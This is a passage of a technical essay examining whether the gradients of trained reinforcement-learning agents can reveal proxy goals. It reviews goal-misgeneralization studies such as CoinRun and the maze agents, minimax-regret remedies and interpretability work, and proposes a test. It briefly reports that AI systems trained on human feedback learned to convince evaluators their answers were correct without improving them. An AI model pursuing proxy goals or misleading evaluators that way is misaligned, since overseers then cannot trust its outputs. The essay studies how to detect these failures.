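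Removing a known proxy may not make a reward model safe. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated proxies, so correcting for length can shift the pressure toward agreement or expressed confidence. Length can also be useful information. In one experiment the paper cites, two methods for reducing the effect of length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

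Ravuru and Srivastava came closer to finding these proxies without being told what to look for. They used an automated search to compare preferred and rejected answers, and found that length and formatting dominated one part of the dataset, where nine of the ten strongest patterns did not involve particular words. In another part, apologetic refusals were the strongest pattern. As with the sentence-pair shortcuts, the language model that proposed the patterns may already have learned about them in training. They also searched only the data, so they did not show that any reward model had learned to use these patterns.

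## What this shows about agents that learn the wrong goal

Premise 5 extends the argument from classifiers to agents. Agents are usually trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. Many training methods also fit a *value function*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Both are functions with gradients, so an inspector can compute an AGOP for either. For Premise 5 to hold, that matrix must reveal the agent's goal.

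### A correct reward and a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, although it could observe that its reward was negative. It still moved skillfully around obstacles.

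A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing in this game usually earns a reward of 0 or 1, which is more than the competent agent earned while pursuing the wrong goal. Improving an agent's skills may even increase the harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world lets an agent with a biased estimate of the reward plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

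Goal misgeneralization also differs from training on a wrong reward. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores highly on that reward while doing something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems trained on human feedback that learned to convince evaluators their answers were correct, without giving more correct answers. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent scores poorly on it in the new situation.

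Langosco, Koch and colleagues formalize the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of agents following fixed rules without a goal. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be able to do the intended task in the new environment.

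Both definitions concern behavior, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require the network to represent its goal internally. An agent can therefore have a proxy goal in this sense even if no direction in its activations corresponds to it. This makes premise 5 an additional claim about how such networks work.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of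 the training levels made this much less common.

Running to the end is consistent with at least two proxy goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The value function learned a different proxy from the policy, although the two shared most of their network. The policy's proxy was moving right, and the value function's was the wall. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the value function's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the predicted value was typically highest just before the agent passed through. A correct reading of the value function would therefore have led an inspector to expect the agent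 to stay at the wall, but it passed through every time.

The researchers also mapped the value function's gradient for single images. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws too. The researchers could not rule out that the coin mattered from the maps alone, and had to compare images with and without a coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent again moved right, past the coin. A second agent kept learning on the test levels, without any reward information there, and generalized correctly. This is a possible remedy, but it needs data from the new situation, which premise 4 excludes.

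### When a proxy goal costs almost nothing

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when training allows an agent to learn the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner therefore gets almost as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese.

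They call each maze a level and scale the total reward in a level, the *return*, to lie between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

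Ordinary training tries to maximize average return, but in practice it only gets within some distance ε of the maximum. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the maximum in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α and ε are both 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.5, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

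If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from another goal, even perfect training doesn't determine which one the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in a lemma that when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, *minimax regret*. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy earns. Training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels to maximize it. If training gets within ε of this objective, the policy's return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the shift. This holds because the policy can observe the level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on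 every level and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. A mouse that ignored the cheese would fail this standard, because the adversary could choose a level where the cheese is somewhere else.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also measures performance against the best possible return. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider this the wrong reference point for judging harm. For example, if the best policy would earn 1 and deploying no agent would earn 0.995, a policy within 0.01 of the best could still be worse than no agent.

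Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games: one with the cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually lies on a dish, and one in which the agent collects keys to open chests. They compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One replays the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest, and the other, called ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones.

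- Ordinary training produced the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training for the corner and for the keys. For the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it.
- All the regret-based methods produced the intended goal in the corner maze when the share was 1%.
- ACCEL did so in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to 0.001%, when it had the exact best return for each level.
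- When ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. The agent rarely did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were unreliable.

ACCEL could prevent the proxy goal even if the starting distribution had no distinguishing levels, as long as its edits could create them. These methods don't require anyone to name the proxy or look inside the network. When a developer has a simulator that can generate situations where a proxy goal fails, these methods are a more direct remedy than inspecting gradients. The AGOP would be most useful where no such simulator exists.

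### What feature learning explains

The first theorem shows that the proxy goal is possible, but it does not predict which of the nearly optimal policies training will find. Simplicity bias partly explains which one it finds. Moving right is easier to learn than reaching the coin because the agent does not need to recognize a coin, and once moving right earns nearly all the available reward, little remains to drive further learning. The XOR theorem describes the same process in a classifier. Rare counterexamples also have a similar effect in both settings, since moving the coin or cheese in a small minority of levels can change which rule the agent learns.

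Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to have simpler features or to provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Their keys and chests game may be an example of more frequent feedback. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

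An agent can also keep using a proxy that no longer matches the goal perfectly. In another maze, the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In a further test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the color more than the shape.

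Agents also have a source of proxies that ordinary classifiers lack, because their own behavior determines what data they see. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls this *policy confounding*. If an agent always picks up a key before reaching a certain place, being there predicts having the key, and the network can rely on location instead of checking for the key. The correlation disappears when the agent arrives by another route.

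Shah and colleagues saw a related effect in a game where an agent collected apples, avoided monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it any reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen levels without monsters and did not make this mistake. An AGOP computed on the 25-step episodes would have averaged over almost no situations in which the goal of collecting shields differs from the intended goal.

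*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's goal from how it was trained, without inspecting the network. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. An inspector could use such predictions to decide which proxy goals to look for.

### Why sensitivity is not pursuit

Suppose two agents both detect the coin and the wall. Let c be +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let w do the same for the wall. The output f is the score for going right minus the score for going left. One agent seeks the coin, with f = c, and the other seeks the wall, with f = w. In training, the coin is always beside the wall, so c = w and the agents behave identically. Their AGOPs over (c, w) still differ, as with the duplicated features of a classifier. The AGOP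 is diag(1, 0) for the coin-seeking agent and diag(0, 1) for the wall-seeking agent, so in this case it reveals the goal, as premise 5 requires.

This success depends on each agent having one goal in all circumstances. Suppose instead that half of the training levels take place by day and half at night. Agent A goes to the coin by day and to the wall at night, and agent B does the opposite. Let k be +1 by day and −1 at night. Agent A's output is then

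f = ½(1 + k)c + ½(1 − k)w,

and swapping c and w gives agent B's. On the training levels, each agent responds only to the coin half the time and only to the wall the other half. The slope along k is ½(c − w) for A and ½(w − c) for B, which is zero whenever the coin is beside the wall. Over (c, w, k), both agents have the AGOP diag(½, ½, 0). If the developers deploy them only by day and the coin moves away from the wall, A goes to the coin and B goes to the wall. The matrix is the same for both, and its last entry gives no hint that daylight matters. As with ink whose effect depends on skin tone, separate matrices would show the difference only if the inspector thought to divide the data that way.

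A goal may also not appear in the gradient. A policy that always moves right has a constant output, so its AGOP is zero. The real CoinRun agent has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so its AGOP would probably reflect mostly those. They affect how the agent moves, but it isn't trying to reach them, so anyone who treated the top eigenvector as the goal would wrongly conclude that the agent was seeking enemies.

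A missing entry in the AGOP would be more informative. The designers know that the coin is the intended feature, so they could check whether the policy responds to it at all, without having to guess the proxy. But this test could raise false alarms, as the game with keys shows. If we ignore distance and time, an agent with K keys and H chests can open min(K, H) chests. On a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an extra key lets the agent open one more chest, but an extra chest changes nothing. A perfect value function for the intended goal therefore has the gradient (1, 0) over (K, H), and so does a value function that simply counts keys. On such levels, both functions have the same AGOP, with a zero entry for chests, although only the second represents the wrong goal. On a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the gradient for the intended goal becomes (0, 1), while the gradient for counting keys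 stays at (1, 0).

An agent that aims to collect keys and one that aims to open chests differ in how they rank outcomes such as holding ten keys or opening three chests. At most steps, either agent would walk toward the nearest key. Their behavior diverges when they have enough keys for the remaining chests, so a matrix averaged over earlier steps would not show the difference.

### Reading the goals of trained agents

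In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked in detail for a goal in a trained network from the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to reach cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

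The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths split, were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Like agents A and B, the network was therefore more likely to seek the cheese in some circumstances than in others.

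A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers looked at the grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced behavior mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

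Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze, but the control was only partial. On a scale where 1 means the agent is certain to take every step of the direct path to a target, editing one channel averaged 0.647 and editing all 11 averaged 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

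This is good evidence that a network can represent the location of a goal in a form people can find and change. It is weaker evidence for premise 5, because the 11 channels tracked the cheese, the intended feature, in a network that often ignored it. An inspector who found these channels and confirmed by intervention that they affected the agent's choices might have wrongly concluded that the agent had learned the right goal.

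The proxy was harder to characterize. The researchers took the network's activations for a maze and subtracted its activations for a version of that maze with a higher reachable corner and no cheese. Adding the difference to the activations made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it had no effect. If a goal behaved like a single direction, both adding and subtracting its vector would change the agent's behavior.

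*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, which are short lists of yes-or-no questions about the situation and simple enough to read directly. In one game, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. Inspecting the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests with a moved goal or moved lava confirmed it. This comes close to meeting premise 4, because the inspection preceded the failure. However, the agent got stuck in the new levels, so by Shah and colleagues' definition this looks more like incompetence than pursuit of a wrong goal.

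*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes whole episodes instead of single decisions. The researchers randomly disturb an agent's actions, measure the effect on its total reward, and fit a simplified causal model to the results. In simulated pendulum control and robot table tennis, this uncovered biases and failure modes. The method explains why a policy earns the reward it does, but it does not identify an alternative goal.

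### Average gradients of policies

No one appears to have published a test of whether the AGOP of a trained agent's policy or value function can reveal a proxy goal. Some researchers have used closely related quantities for other purposes.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) averages the absolute slope of a policy along each input to find which measurements dominate the control of an industrial compressed-air system. The pressure and the short-term forecast typically dominated. This average resembles the AGOP's diagonal and has the same limits, since it shows what the controller responds to but not what its goal is.

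*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studied policies that receive the goal as an input, such as a desired arrangement of objects. Training on more distant goals made the policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, even when the researchers tested them on nearby goals. A distant goal gives less information about the next action. For example, if a robot has to move three objects, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement. When the researchers trained policies to imitate the gradients of a policy that had learned only nearby goals, performance improved significantly across a set of 16 environments. A policy's gradients can therefore reveal that it neglects the intended goal, and changing them can improve its behavior. But here the goal was a labeled input, so the researchers knew which gradients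 to measure.

Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the closest use of the AGOP itself in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*. They train robots to copy demonstrations and compute the policy's AGOP during training. An added penalty shrinks all but the leading eigenvalues, so that the policy responds to few directions. The penalty applies separately to each group of states where the policy already responds to similar directions.

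One of Christie and colleagues' simulations contained a shortcut. A switch determined which of two goals the robot should reach, and in the demonstrations the irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal. Once that correlation disappeared, a simple network trained by ordinary imitation ended up 7.0 units from the goal on average, compared with 3.2 with the penalty. A version of the penalty that used one average over all the states did worse than no penalty, because the relevant inputs changed with the switch. This is the problem of agents A and B in a real experiment, and it suggests that an inspector should also compute the AGOP for separate groups of states. Christie and colleagues used the AGOP to shape policies and did not test whether people could find a shortcut with it. If the irrelevant inputs had matched the goal perfectly, the penalty would not have favored the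 goal over them.

CoinRun would be suitable for a direct test of premise 5:

1. Train many agents from different random starts. For half of them, keep the coin at the end of every level. For the others, move it often enough that they learn to seek it.
2. Using only levels with the coin at the end, compute the AGOP of each policy and each value function at several layers, both overall and for separate groups of states. For the policy, one output should cover many steps, such as the measure of path probability that Mini and colleagues used.
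3. Give the results to inspectors who don't know how each agent was trained, and ask them to predict what it will do if the coin moves or the wall becomes permeable.
4. Run those tests and score the predictions.
5. Compare the scores with those of people who saw the same levels but no gradients.

The last comparison is necessary because anyone who notices that the coin is always on the right might guess that an agent will learn to move right. The gradients would have to help inspectors tell the two groups of agents apart. If inspectors did this by finding that one group doesn't respond to the coin, the result would support only a limited form of premise 5, in which the AGOP shows that the intended goal is absent. To predict that an agent will run through the wall, inspectors would have to identify the proxy goal itself.
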